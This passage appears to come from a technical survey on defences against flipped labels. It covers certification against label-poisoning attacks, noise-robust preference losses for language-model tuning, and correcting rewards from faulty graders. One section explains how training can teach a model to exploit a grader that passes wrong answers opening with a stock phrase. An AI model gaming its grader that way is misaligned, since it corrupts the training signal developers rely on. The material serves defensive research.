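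Training thousands of classifiers would be slow, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use least-squares linear classifiers. Such a classifier's score for an input is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. A formula bounds the chance that random flips change the sign of this sum, so the certificate needs no sampling.

Bal and colleagues compared this method with FLORAL on the digits 1 and 7. With 10% of the labels flipped, smoothing at q = 0.1 reached 86.8% accuracy and FLORAL 97.8%. With 25% flipped, the figures were 70.6% and 83.0%. On Moon, smoothing scored only 55.7% even with clean labels, which is too close to guessing for the comparison to be informative. They attribute much of the difference to smoothing's linear classifier, which can't fit complex patterns. The comparison covers only accuracy and not certificates, which FLORAL doesn't provide.

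### Certificates from voting over separate groups

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) describes a certificate that works with any classifier, including a deep network. The learner divides the training examples into separate groups, trains one classifier on each group and takes a vote. A rule that depends only on the input assigns each example to its group, so flipping a label can't move the example to another group. One flip can therefore change only one classifier's vote.

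Suppose 34 of 50 classifiers vote for "letter" and 16 for "memo". Each flip can move at most one vote from "letter" to "memo", reducing its lead of 18 by at most two. Nine flips could produce a tie, so the prediction is safe against any eight flips.

More groups allow more votes but leave each classifier fewer labels to learn from. If an attacker changes only labels, every classifier can learn from all the inputs as unlabelled data and take labels only from its own group. This makes the method better suited to label flips than to attacks that also alter the inputs.

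### Exact certificates for SVMs and wide networks

Smoothing and voting certificates may fail to certify a prediction even when no attack can change it. An exact certificate determines whether an attack can change the prediction.

For an SVM with a very small C and no constant term, it is easy to certify how many flipped labels a prediction can withstand. Such an SVM is the unhinged classifier whatever the labels, and its score is proportional to the sum of yᵢK(x, xᵢ). Suppose an input's similarities to the positive examples are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and its similarities to the negative ones are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The sum is 2.7 − 0.7 = 2.0. Flipping the most similar positive example lowers it by 1.8, to 0.2, and flipping the next one lowers it to −1.4. No single flip can therefore change the prediction, but some pairs of flips can.

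At larger values of C, a flip also changes the influence of other examples, and sorting by similarity is no longer enough. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues handle this case in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) and extend the analysis to neural networks. As a network gets wider, its weights move less during training, and its behaviour approaches that of a linear model with fixed features, whose kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. Training a very wide network with the hinge loss and a penalty on its weights therefore amounts to training an SVM with that kernel.

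The certificate replaces the training problem with the conditions its solution must satisfy. These conditions link each example's influence to whether its margin is above, below or exactly 1. Binary variables record which case applies to each example and whether the attacker flips its label. Solving the resulting mixed-integer linear program gives the flips that lower a given input's score the most. If the lowest score is still positive, no attack within the budget can change a positive prediction.

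The result is exact for an SVM and for the infinitely wide network, but approximate for a network of finite width. Mixed-integer programs can also take exponentially long to solve in the worst case, which limits the method to small numbers of labelled examples.

### Certified and attacked accuracy

Certified accuracy at k flips is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which it has a certificate for k flips. Attacked accuracy is the share it gets right after one particular attack. Accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between the two. A stronger attack can lower attacked accuracy, and a better proof can raise certified accuracy.

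Certified accuracy can be lower than accuracy under the worst attack even when every certificate is exact, because each certificate covers only one input. Suppose each of two test inputs is classified by a majority vote of five training examples, the two sets don't overlap, and all ten labels are correct. Three flips can overturn either prediction, so certified accuracy at three flips is zero. Overturning both takes six flips, so the worst three-flip attack leaves accuracy at 50%.

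A certificate also applies after an attack. If the attacker flipped at most k labels and the prediction is certified against up to k flips of the recorded labels, then training on the original labels would have given the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, but the flips didn't cause the error.

Certificates usually cover far fewer flips than attack experiments use. Bal and colleagues trained on 500 Moon examples, so flipping 25% of the labels means 125 flips. To certify a prediction against that many, the voting method would need a lead of more than 250 votes, which requires at least 251 groups with about two labels each. For attacks of that size, the only evidence available may be accuracy under the attacks that somebody has tried.

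## Flipped preferences and faulty graders in language-model training, 2023 to 2026

Developers often tune a language model on comparisons between answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person or another model judges which is better. Each comparison is a binary classification example, with the pair of answers as the input and a label of +1 if the first answer is better or −1 if the second is. A rater who picks the worse answer flips the label.

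The Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of how raters choose between two answers, assumes that each answer has a hidden reward. If answer a's reward exceeds answer b's by d, a rater prefers a with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so a gap of 2.2 means a 90% chance of picking a. Developers can fit a reward model to these comparisons with the logistic loss, then train the language model to write answers with high rewards.

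Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. Let π(a) be the probability that the model in training gives to answer a, and π₀(a) the probability it gave before this stage. If the label records a as better than b, the margin is

z = β·[log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))],

and the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)). The constant β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. With β = 0.1, the model can reach a margin of 2.2 by raising the probability of each token in a 200-token answer by about 12%.

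### Smoothing the labels or correcting the loss

Suppose each recorded preference is wrong with probability ρ. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing. It averages the losses for the recorded label and the opposite one, with weights 1 − ρ and ρ. Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) present in *Provably Robust DPO*, applies the corrected logistic loss that Natarajan and colleagues derived in 2013. If ℓ(z) is the DPO loss, the two alternatives are

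cDPO: ℓ(z) + ρz

rDPO: ℓ(z) − ρz/(1 − 2ρ).

They change the loss in opposite directions. The table gives the downward slope of each loss for ρ = 0.1. This slope measures how strongly training pushes the margin up.

| Margin z | −4 | 0 | 2.2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.002 |
| cDPO | 0.882 | 0.400 | 0.000 | −0.098 |
| rDPO | 1.107 | 0.625 | 0.225 | 0.127 |

The cDPO loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), about 2.2 when ρ = 0.1, and increases for larger margins. The rDPO loss decreases without limit as the margin grows.

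If many raters compared the same two answers and one was plainly better, 90% of the labels would favour it. DPO would settle at a margin of 2.2, which corresponds to that share. cDPO would smooth these labels again, lowering the share to 82% and the margin to 1.5, whereas rDPO would recover the clean preference of 100%. But most comparisons have only one label, so a flexible model can also fit the wrong labels, and rDPO pushes the model towards them harder than DPO does. cDPO's limit on the margin at least stops the model from becoming ever more confident in an error.

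Chowdhury and colleagues also consider the forward correction of Patrini and colleagues but leave it out of their experiments. They object that it is biased, although it still has the right minimiser.

### The evidence for robust DPO

The guarantee for rDPO is strongest for a model with fixed features and d trainable weights. With n comparisons, the error in the weights is at most of the order of

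(1/(1 − 2ρ))·√(d/n).

The shortfall in average reward shrinks at the same rate if the starting model's answers cover the features well. Matching DPO trained on clean labels therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many comparisons, or 1.6 times as many at ρ = 0.1 and 25 times as many at ρ = 0.4. For a full neural network, the bound includes a term that more data does not remove.

Chowdhury and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so they could label the preference pairs correctly and then flip 40% of the labels. They also tested the same corrections on a reward model, followed by training with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the average reward at the end of training.

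| Training method | Clean labels | 40% flipped, uncorrected | 40% flipped, smoothed | 40% flipped, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Smoothing made DPO worse but helped the reward model. The task suited the flip model unusually well because pairs with similar rewards had been discarded, which left few ambiguous comparisons.

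They then used Anthropic's helpful-harmless (HH) data, whose noise rate is unknown. A judge compared the model's answers with the recorded winners, and the score was the improvement in win rate over the starting model. With Llama-2-7b, the improvement was 51.2% for rDPO, 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. They chose ρ = 0.1 because it worked best for rDPO on part of the test set, then used the same value for cDPO, so the comparison favours rDPO.

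A later test by another group found no such advantage. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 comparisons from HH and, separately, 20,000 from UltraFeedback. They gave rDPO the true rate of added flips. GPT-4o-mini then judged the trained model's answers against reference answers, and the table shows how often it preferred the trained model's.

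| Loss | HH, no added flips | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| cDPO | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Logistic-sigmoid blend | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

Nishimori and colleagues were promoting the ramp and sigmoid losses, so they had a reason to want good results in the last two rows. They had no obvious reason to favour DPO over rDPO, and those two are within half a point of each other throughout.

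### Symmetric and bounded losses for preferences

SymPO keeps the DPO margin but replaces the logistic loss with a symmetric one, so it needs no estimate of the flip rate. The accompanying proof shows that with unlimited data the resulting reward ranks answers correctly, and that a correct ranking is enough to make the tuned model better than the starting one, but it does not guarantee the best possible model.

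The sigmoid loss beats DPO by 2.5 and 5.2 points with 40% of the labels flipped. But it also leads by 1.3 and 3.0 points with no added flips, so about half of its advantage doesn't come from the added noise. The original labels may contain errors, or the sigmoid loss may suit β = 0.1, the value used for all the methods.

The gaps are larger in a synthetic test, where images of digits stand in for answers and the larger digit has the higher reward. With 40% of the labels flipped, a network trained for a hundred epochs picked the larger digit 58.3% of the time with the logistic loss, 61.6% with the unhinged loss, 68.8% with the sigmoid and 70.8% with the ramp. Without added flips, the unhinged loss reached only 77.7%, compared with 89.8% for the logistic loss.

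Nishimori and colleagues also argue that unequal flip rates are harmless in comparisons. Swapping the two answers reverses both the label and the sign of the score difference, so the loss stays the same. If raters tend to favour the first answer they see and the order is random, every comparison has the same average flip rate, which a symmetric loss can tolerate.

Their motivating example, however, is a rater who favours GPT-4's answers over an older model's regardless of quality. This bias depends on which model wrote the answer, not on the answer's position, so swapping positions does not remove it. Suppose GPT-4's answer is truly better in 60% of pairs, and the rater picks it in all of those and in 40% of the pairs where it is worse. Only 16% of the labels are then wrong. A reward function that always favours GPT-4 is wrong on 40% of pairs but disagrees with 24% of the labels. One that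 errs only on a fifth of the pairs where GPT-4's answer is better is wrong on 12% of pairs but disagrees with 28% of the labels. Minimising the 0-1 loss, which is symmetric, would therefore select the function that always favours GPT-4.

A separate proposal, Hölder-DPO, comes from robust statistics. *Affine Invariant Divergences associated with Composite Scores and its Applications* (2013) explains that a method is "redescending" if an outlier's influence tends to zero as the outlier becomes more extreme. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proves that DPO, cDPO, rDPO and two other variants lack this property. All three losses in the table of slopes are steep at a margin of −4, so an example there strongly affects training, however likely its label is to be wrong.

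Hölder-DPO multiplies the DPO gradient of a flipped example by p^γ, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label and z is the margin. With γ = 1, this reduces the size of the gradient at a margin of −4 from 0.982 to 0.018. The reduced gradient is the slope of generalised cross-entropy from 2018 with q = γ, and at γ = 1 it is the slope of the sigmoid loss. SymPO uses the sigmoid loss, so it also ignores extreme outliers.

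Fujisawa and colleagues assume that an accurate model would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. This assumption fits blatant errors but not close calls. If raters should prefer one answer 55% of the time, an accurate model still gives a flipped label a probability of 45%, and Hölder-DPO will hardly reduce its weight. Their proof also leaves out the terms of the influence that don't depend on the flipped example, whereas the 2013 analysis shows that some members of the same family of scores are not redescending for normal distributions. Fujisawa and colleagues report state-of-the-art robustness and use the tuned model to find suspect labels in the HH data. Removing those labels improved the results of several tuning methods.

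### When raters really disagree

The flip model assumes that one answer is truly better and that anyone who chose the other made a mistake. But raters may want different things. If 70% prefer a short answer and 30% a detailed one, the minority are labeling their own preference correctly.

Different losses lead to different results on such a split. The table shows where training would converge with ρ = 0.1, given many ratings and a flexible enough model.

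| Loss | Predicted share preferring the short answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70% | 0.85 |
| cDPO | 66% | 0.66 |
| rDPO | 75% | 1.10 |
| Sigmoid | Not estimated | Unlimited |

DPO reproduces the split between majority and minority preferences. rDPO treats part of the minority as label error, and with ρ = 0.3 it would treat the whole minority that way and increase the margin without limit. The sigmoid loss, like other symmetric losses, increases the margin without limit for any majority, so it is a poor fit for a developer who wants the model to reflect how strongly people favour an answer, because that information is lost.

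It is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether 30% of them are errors or reflect the preferences of a 30% minority. Chowdhury and colleagues count both ambiguous and incorrect preferences as noise. Fujisawa and colleagues cite reports that more than 25% of the HH feedback is inconsistent, but inconsistent feedback isn't necessarily wrong. Asking the same raters again would help, because they should give the same answer if it reflects a preference but are unlikely to repeat a careless mistake.

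Even pure mistakes probably don't occur at a uniform rate. Nishimori and colleagues note that raters are more likely to mislabel two similar answers than two very different ones, and they leave this kind of noise to future work.

### Correcting the rewards from a faulty grader

For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers can replace raters with an automatic grader. The model writes several answers to a problem, and the grader gives each a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Training then makes the passed answers more likely. Graders sometimes reject correct answers and pass wrong ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which over 38% of the answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. Such a checker might reject 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3.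 They also cite false-pass rates of 35% to 66.8% for language-model judges when an answer opens with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

Let p be the probability that the grader passes a wrong answer, and n the probability that it fails a correct one. (The 38% is not n. If the checker fails 60% of all answers and its passes are all right, n is about 36%; if it fails 30%, n is 14%.) A correct answer earns 1 − n on average and a wrong one earns p. If R is the true reward, 1 or 0, then

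average r = (1 − p − n)·R + p.

Solving for R gives the corrected reward:

(r − p)/(1 − p − n).

If the grader passes 10% of wrong answers (p = 0.1) and fails 20% of correct ones (n = 0.2), a pass scores 1.286 and a fail scores −0.143. A correct answer then scores 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 on average, and a wrong one scores 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.

In the basic training algorithm, adding the same constant to every reward does not change the average update, because a model's answers cannot all become more likely at once. The correction's only effect on the average update is therefore to divide it by 0.7. The uncorrected rewards already push the model in the right direction on average, but less strongly. This makes the penalty for drifting from the starting model in effect 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as strong as the developer intended. Lowering the penalty would have the same effect as the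 correction.

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), removes even that difference. It takes a group of answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight answers pass, each pass becomes 1.29 and each fail −0.77, whether the developer starts from raw or corrected rewards.

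Cai and colleagues recognise this and replace the group's standard deviation with a fixed or slowly changing scale. They also subtract from each corrected reward the average of the others in its group. But p cancels in that subtraction, so the method differs from uncorrected training on the same scale only by the factor 1/(1 − p − n). Their synthetic tests compare it with uncorrected GRPO, but not with uncorrected rewards on a fixed scale.

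The change of scale may matter more than the correction. When a model gets all eight answers wrong and the grader passes one by mistake, GRPO gives that answer a weight of 2.65, compared with 1 for a pass in a group where half the answers pass. If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the weights are 0.875 and 0.5, so grading errors on problems the model can't solve have less relative influence.

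The paper also proposes a "forward" correction that needs only n. It gives a pass the weight n and a fail the weight n − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example, without subtracting a group average. Correct answers then have an average weight of zero and wrong ones −0.7, so the model learns by making wrong answers less likely. These weights are also the raw reward minus a constant, so the average direction of the update is the same. On finite samples the correction behaves differently, because a group in which every answer fails still changes the model.

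To estimate n during training, Cai and colleagues used a small language model to recheck a random tenth of the failed answers. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
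| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain checker. The plain checker did slightly better on two of the four models by a looser measure, whether at least one of eight attempts is right. Appeals without the correction lowered accuracy on three of the four, and the judge did worse than the checker every time. Training with the judge left the Llama model less accurate than it was before training.

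In a further test, the grader's errors depended on the format of the answer. The simulated grader passed 20% of wrong answers. It failed 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Accuracy for the smaller Qwen model was 17.6% without correction, 31.2% with the corrected reward and 31.9% with the forward version. Both formulas treat every format alike, so they can't have removed the differences between formats. The gains probably came from the other changes to GRPO.

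Errors that depend on what the model writes are the most serious problem for this approach, because training can teach the model to exploit them. Suppose a grader passes 10% of ordinary wrong answers but 66.8% of those that open with the stock phrase. With p = 0.1 and n = 0.2, the corrected reward averages 0 for an ordinary wrong answer, 0.81 for a wrong answer with the phrase, and 1 for a correct answer. The correction widens the gap between the two kinds of wrong answer from 0.57 to 0.81. For such errors, Cai and colleagues recommend combining the correction with a better grader or with a model of how the grader's reliability varies.

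## What robustness costs when the labels are clean, and how its strength is chosen

Developers usually have to choose a defence before they know how many labels are wrong. If few are, the defence may lower accuracy. Most defences have a setting for their strength, such as the assumed noise rate μ in the 2011 kernel correction, the parameter q in generalised cross-entropy (GCE), or the number of flips that FLORAL simulates. Setting it too high can reduce accuracy more than the wrong labels would have.

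### Accuracy with no added noise

Robust training can reduce accuracy when the labels are clean, by an amount that varies widely. In 2006, clipping the hinge loss left Collobert and colleagues' test errors almost unchanged. In 2011, Biggio and colleagues found that the kernel correction did not reduce accuracy on an artificial data set with 300 features and 400 examples. On real data they did find a trade-off, and a high μ hurt accuracy where accuracy on clean labels was already low. In 2015, van Rooyen and colleagues reported a much larger difference on DNA sequences with clean labels, where a classifier trained with their unhinged loss had a 19% error rate and one trained with squared loss had 2%.

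Of the robust losses, mean absolute error (MAE) reduces the accuracy of deep networks the most when the labels are clean. The table gives accuracies without added noise from two sets of experiments in 2026. Both used an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, and averaged three runs.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, Lemire Paquin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Hu and Ma | CIFAR-100, Lemire Paquin and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Hu and Ma |
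|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5% | 90.4% | 77.3% | 71.4% |
| MAE | 88.8% | – | 16.7% | – |
| GCE | 93.5% | 89.3% | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| SCE | 93.0% | 91.3% | 76.4% | 70.6% |
| NCE | – | 75.2% | – | 29.5% |
| NCE + RCE | 90.9% | 91.0% | 68.2% | 68.0% |
| NCE + AGCE | 91.1% | 90.9% | 68.6% | 69.0% |
| ANL | 91.7% | 91.9% | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| Epsilon-softmax + MAE | – | 91.1% | – | 70.0% |
| Unhinged | 93.0% | – | 74.7% | – |
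| SGCE | 93.1% | – | 74.6% | – |
| α-MAE | 92.6% | – | 74.0% | – |
| BEF | – | 91.6% | – | 71.9% |
| BQF | – | 91.6% | – | 71.5% |

Whether a robust loss appears to reduce accuracy on clean labels depends on which cross-entropy baseline it is compared with. In Hu and Ma's runs, BEF beats cross-entropy by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. But the cross-entropy baseline of Lemire Paquin and colleagues beats BEF by 1.8 and 5.3 points. The two groups' results for NCE + RCE, NCE + AGCE and ANL agree to within half a point, so the networks and data probably don't explain the different cross-entropy results. Weight decay is a likelier explanation, because Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned it separately for each loss. They tuned it at 80% noise, so cross-entropy might do even better with settings chosen for clean labels. BEF might also gain from the same tuning.

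Within their own runs with clean labels, the robust losses lower accuracy by at most about three points on CIFAR-10, apart from MAE, but by 2.6 to 16 points on CIFAR-100. SCE is an exception on CIFAR-100, where it loses only 0.9 points but offers hardly any protection against wrong labels.

SVM defences can also lose little accuracy when the labels are clean. On clean Moon data, Bal and colleagues report 96.8% for an ordinary SVM, 96.6% for both FLORAL and K-LID-SVM, 94.0% for the 2011 correction and 88.1% for relabelling by nearest neighbours. The 2011 correction should have scored the same as the ordinary SVM, because they say they matched its noise parameter μ to the share of flipped labels, which is zero here, and with μ = 0 the correction changes nothing. They presumably used a positive value.

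Their film-review results are weaker evidence of how much a defence lowers accuracy when the labels are clean. Every method, including RoBERTa itself, scored between 91.08% and 91.15%. The features had already been learned from clean labels, so a defence could do little to reduce accuracy.

### Where the cost comes from

MAE fails on CIFAR-100 mostly because its gradients are so small at the start of training that optimisation is slow. Changing the size of the gradients recovers most of the accuracy, so the failure is not inherent to the loss. α-MAE, which rescales MAE and mixes it with the unhinged loss, reaches 74.0%. Similarly, NCE scores 29.5% alone and 68.0% with reverse cross-entropy added.

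GCE probably has the same problem in a milder form. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues used a late drop in learning rate, GCE's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 61.4% to 66.6%, while cross-entropy's fell from 77.3% to 75.2%.

A bounded loss can also keep a network from learning hard examples that are correctly labelled. Suppose 5% of the pictures in a class are unusual, and a network that has learned the typical ones assigns a probability of 0.01 to the correct label of an unusual one. MAE then treats that picture exactly like a mislabelled one. Training for longer may not help much, since the network already fits the typical pictures. Overall accuracy can hide this problem, because getting every unusual picture wrong would lower accuracy on that class by only five points.

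Loss correction has a different cost, which is extra variance. The correction divides by 1 − ρ+ − ρ−, so the bound of Natarajan and colleagues allows the loss to become steeper by the inverse of that number when the rates are equal:

| Noise rates ρ+/ρ− | 0/0 | 0.3/0.3 | 0.45/0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 − ρ+ − ρ−) | 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Examples needed for the same sampling term | 1× | 6.25× | 100× |

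If the labels are clean and the learner knows it, the factor is 1 and the correction has no downside. Assuming noise that isn't there makes the classifier worse, mostly by adding bias. With an assumed noise rate of 0.45, the corrected logistic loss is the ordinary one minus 4.5 times the margin, so it is close to a multiple of the unhinged loss.

The remaining cause is a restricted choice of classifiers. An SVM with a very small C, or a kernel correction with μ near 0.5, gives nearly every example the same influence and cannot produce some boundaries needed to separate the classes. The unhinged loss's 19% error on DNA sequences is probably an example. More data reduces variance, and longer or faster training helps with slow optimisation, but neither can produce a boundary that the method cannot represent.

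### Gains on supposedly clean labels

Some defences raise accuracy even without added noise. Xu and colleagues' robust SVMs did so on speech sounds, and the sigmoid loss did so in Nishimori and colleagues' preference tests.

One explanation is regularisation, because a defence that limits the influence of single examples also limits overfitting to correctly labelled ones. Developers can often get the same benefit more simply. For example, BEF has a small lead over cross-entropy, but tuning weight decay better appears to help more than changing the loss.

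The original labels may also contain errors, as RVL-CDIP's do, so a gain at "zero noise" may be a gain at some unknown noise rate.

Errors in the test labels, by contrast, can make a defence seem to reduce accuracy when it doesn't. If a defence stopped a classifier from labelling RVL-CDIP's placeholder pages as advertisements, its measured accuracy would fall, because most of those pages have the same wrong label in the test set. By Volkov and colleagues' count of wrong validation labels, a classifier that was always right would score only about 88% on ImageNet. A small drop in accuracy on a benchmark with uncorrected test labels is therefore weak evidence that a defence makes a classifier worse.

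### Assuming the wrong noise rate

For the corrected logistic loss, one can work out the effect of a wrong noise rate exactly. Suppose the labels have uniform noise at rate ρ but the learner assumes rate r. For an example with margin z under its true label, the corrected loss averages

ℓ(z) − z·(r − ρ)/(1 − 2r),

where ℓ is the logistic loss. The second term disappears when r = ρ. On clean labels with r = 0.2 it is −z/3, an extra reward for large margins.

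With a flexible model, this makes the classifier overconfident but doesn't change which class it predicts. An input whose true probability of being positive is 0.7 gets a prediction of 0.83, and at 0.8 or above the score grows without limit. An input at 0.5 stays at 0.5. Accuracy can therefore be good while the predicted probabilities are badly wrong.

An error in the difference between the two rates is more serious because it moves the threshold. If the labels are clean and the learner assumes ρ+ = 0.3 and ρ− = 0.1, it classifies an input as positive whenever the true probability of a positive label is above 0.4.

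Natarajan and colleagues found that misstated noise rates did mild harm, but their true rates were equal for both classes, at 0, 0.2 or 0.4, and they shifted both assumed rates by the same amount. Rates can't be negative, so on clean labels they could only have raised both together, which leaves the threshold unchanged. Their results are reassuring about errors in the overall level of noise, but are weaker evidence about errors in the difference between the classes' rates.

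### Choosing the strength with noisy validation labels

Someone who knew how likely label noise was could choose a loss by comparing expected accuracies. On CIFAR-100, Lemire Paquin and colleagues found that α-MAE scored 3.3 points lower than cross-entropy with clean labels and 18.2 points higher with 40% uniform noise. If these were the only two possibilities, α-MAE would have the higher expected accuracy whenever the chance of the noisy case was above about 15%. People rarely know that chance, so they tune on held-out data, whose labels usually come from the same source as the training labels.

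Biggio and colleagues argued that ordinary cross-validation can't be used to choose μ, because it estimates accuracy on labels like those at hand. Those labels are clean before an attack, so the estimate doesn't reflect the benefit of protection. After an attack, the held-out labels contain the attacker's flips too.

Natarajan and colleagues nevertheless chose their noise rates and class weights by cross-validation on noisy labels. (By their description, they set the kernel width by tuning an ordinary SVM on noise-free data, which a real user wouldn't have.)

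Under uniform noise, tuning on noisy labels is sound in principle. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, apply the theory of symmetric losses to the error rate. Below the usual limit on ρ, the classifier with the lowest error on noisy labels also has the lowest error on clean ones. However, its accuracy on noisy labels is a poor estimate of its accuracy on clean ones. In their example, eight pictures are labelled "chihuahua" but four show muffins, so a classifier that calls only the real chihuahuas "chihuahua" agrees with just half of the labels.

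This ranking holds for expected errors, but the worse of two classifiers can still score higher on a finite validation set. For example, with ten classes and 5,000 validation examples, two classifiers might disagree on 5% of inputs, with only the first correct on 3% and only the second correct on 2%. The first is then more accurate by one percentage point. The chance of picking the second is about 0.1% with clean validation labels, 6% with 60% uniform noise and 26% with 80%. Differences between robust losses are often about one point.

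Class-conditional noise can reverse the ranking even with unlimited validation data. Suppose the classes are equally common, with ρ+ = 0.3 and ρ− = 0.1:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives missed | 5% | 16% |
| Negatives called positive | 10% | 2% |
| Error on true labels | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Error on recorded labels | 25.0% | 24.0% |
| Balanced accuracy on recorded labels | 76.6% | 75.6% |

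A is better, but B agrees with more of the recorded labels because this noise makes a false alarm count twice as much as a missed positive. Weighting the validation errors by 0.6 and 0.4 would correctly rank A above B. But those weights depend on the difference between the noise rates, which may be what the user is trying to tune.

Tuning for balanced accuracy avoids the problem because class-conditional noise doesn't change how classifiers rank on that measure. But when one class is rare, the classifier chosen this way may not have the lowest error rate.

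Flips chosen by an attacker mislead validation when they outnumber the correct labels for some kind of input. Suppose an attacker flips every label on a kind of input that makes up 5% of both the training and validation data. A classifier that has learned the flipped labels can then agree with all the validation labels, while one that has resisted them appears to have an error of 5%, so tuning on validation error would favour the weaker defence.

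A validation set with the same kind of flips can still expose the damage from some successful attacks. In the earlier attack on the unhinged classifier, the attacker flipped 10% of all labels, spread over half of the inputs. The damaged classifier got that whole half wrong, so it would disagree with 40% of the labels in a validation set attacked the same way, while an undamaged classifier would disagree with 10%.

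Checking a few labels can settle many of these cases, because two classifiers differ in accuracy only on inputs where their predictions differ. For the pair that disagree on 5% of 5,000 inputs, checking the labels of those inputs, about 250, gives the same comparison as checking all 5,000.

### Stopping before the network fits the errors

For deep networks, the length of training also controls the strength of a defence. A network tends to learn common patterns first and fit individual errors later, so stopping at the right moment can limit the harm from wrong labels even with an ordinary loss. According to Toner and Storkey, most papers that propose robust losses train for a fixed number of epochs instead of stopping early.

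FLORAL's results show how much the stopping point can matter, even for SVMs. Bal and colleagues report both the highest test accuracy during training and the final accuracy. With 15% of the Moon labels flipped, FLORAL led the ordinary SVM by more than nine points at the end of training, but by only about three when each was at its peak (92.4% against 89.2%). Much of FLORAL's advantage here therefore comes from not getting worse as training continues. Finding those peaks required clean test labels, though, so a real user might not stop at the right moment.

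Toner and Storkey propose stopping training when accuracy on a noisy validation set stops improving. Their theory supports this for uniform noise but suggests it would be unreliable for other kinds. In their experiments on standard image data, though, it worked nearly as well as stopping with clean labels for six robust losses, including under non-uniform and class-conditional noise. This is probably because early stopping compares successive versions of one network, and both kinds of error tend to rise once the network starts memorising. The reversal in the table requires two classifiers that trade one kind of error for the other. These results therefore don't justify using accuracy on noisy labels to choose class weights or noise rates.

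Holding out validation data leaves fewer examples for training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, avoid this with a method called Label Wave:

1. After each epoch, count the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.
2. Average this count over the last few epochs to smooth out random variation.
3. Save the network whenever the average reaches a new low, and stop after a set number of epochs without one.

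The count falls while the network learns common patterns. Yuan and colleagues observed that it then rises when the network starts to fit wrong labels, because fitting them also disturbs its predictions for correctly labelled examples. In their main illustration, more than half of the correctly labelled examples no longer had stable predictions after this point. The count falls again as the network memorises the training set, so the method uses the first low point. They report that the method works in a variety of settings and improves other methods for noisy labels, but that it fails in some cases.

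The count uses no labels, so unequal noise rates can't bias it the way they bias validation accuracy. But it only works if wrong labels cause visible disruption. A network can learn a consistent error, such as labelling every placeholder page an advertisement, as easily as a correct pattern, and the count would probably not reveal it. With clean labels there may be no real turning point, and a random rise in the count could end training too early.
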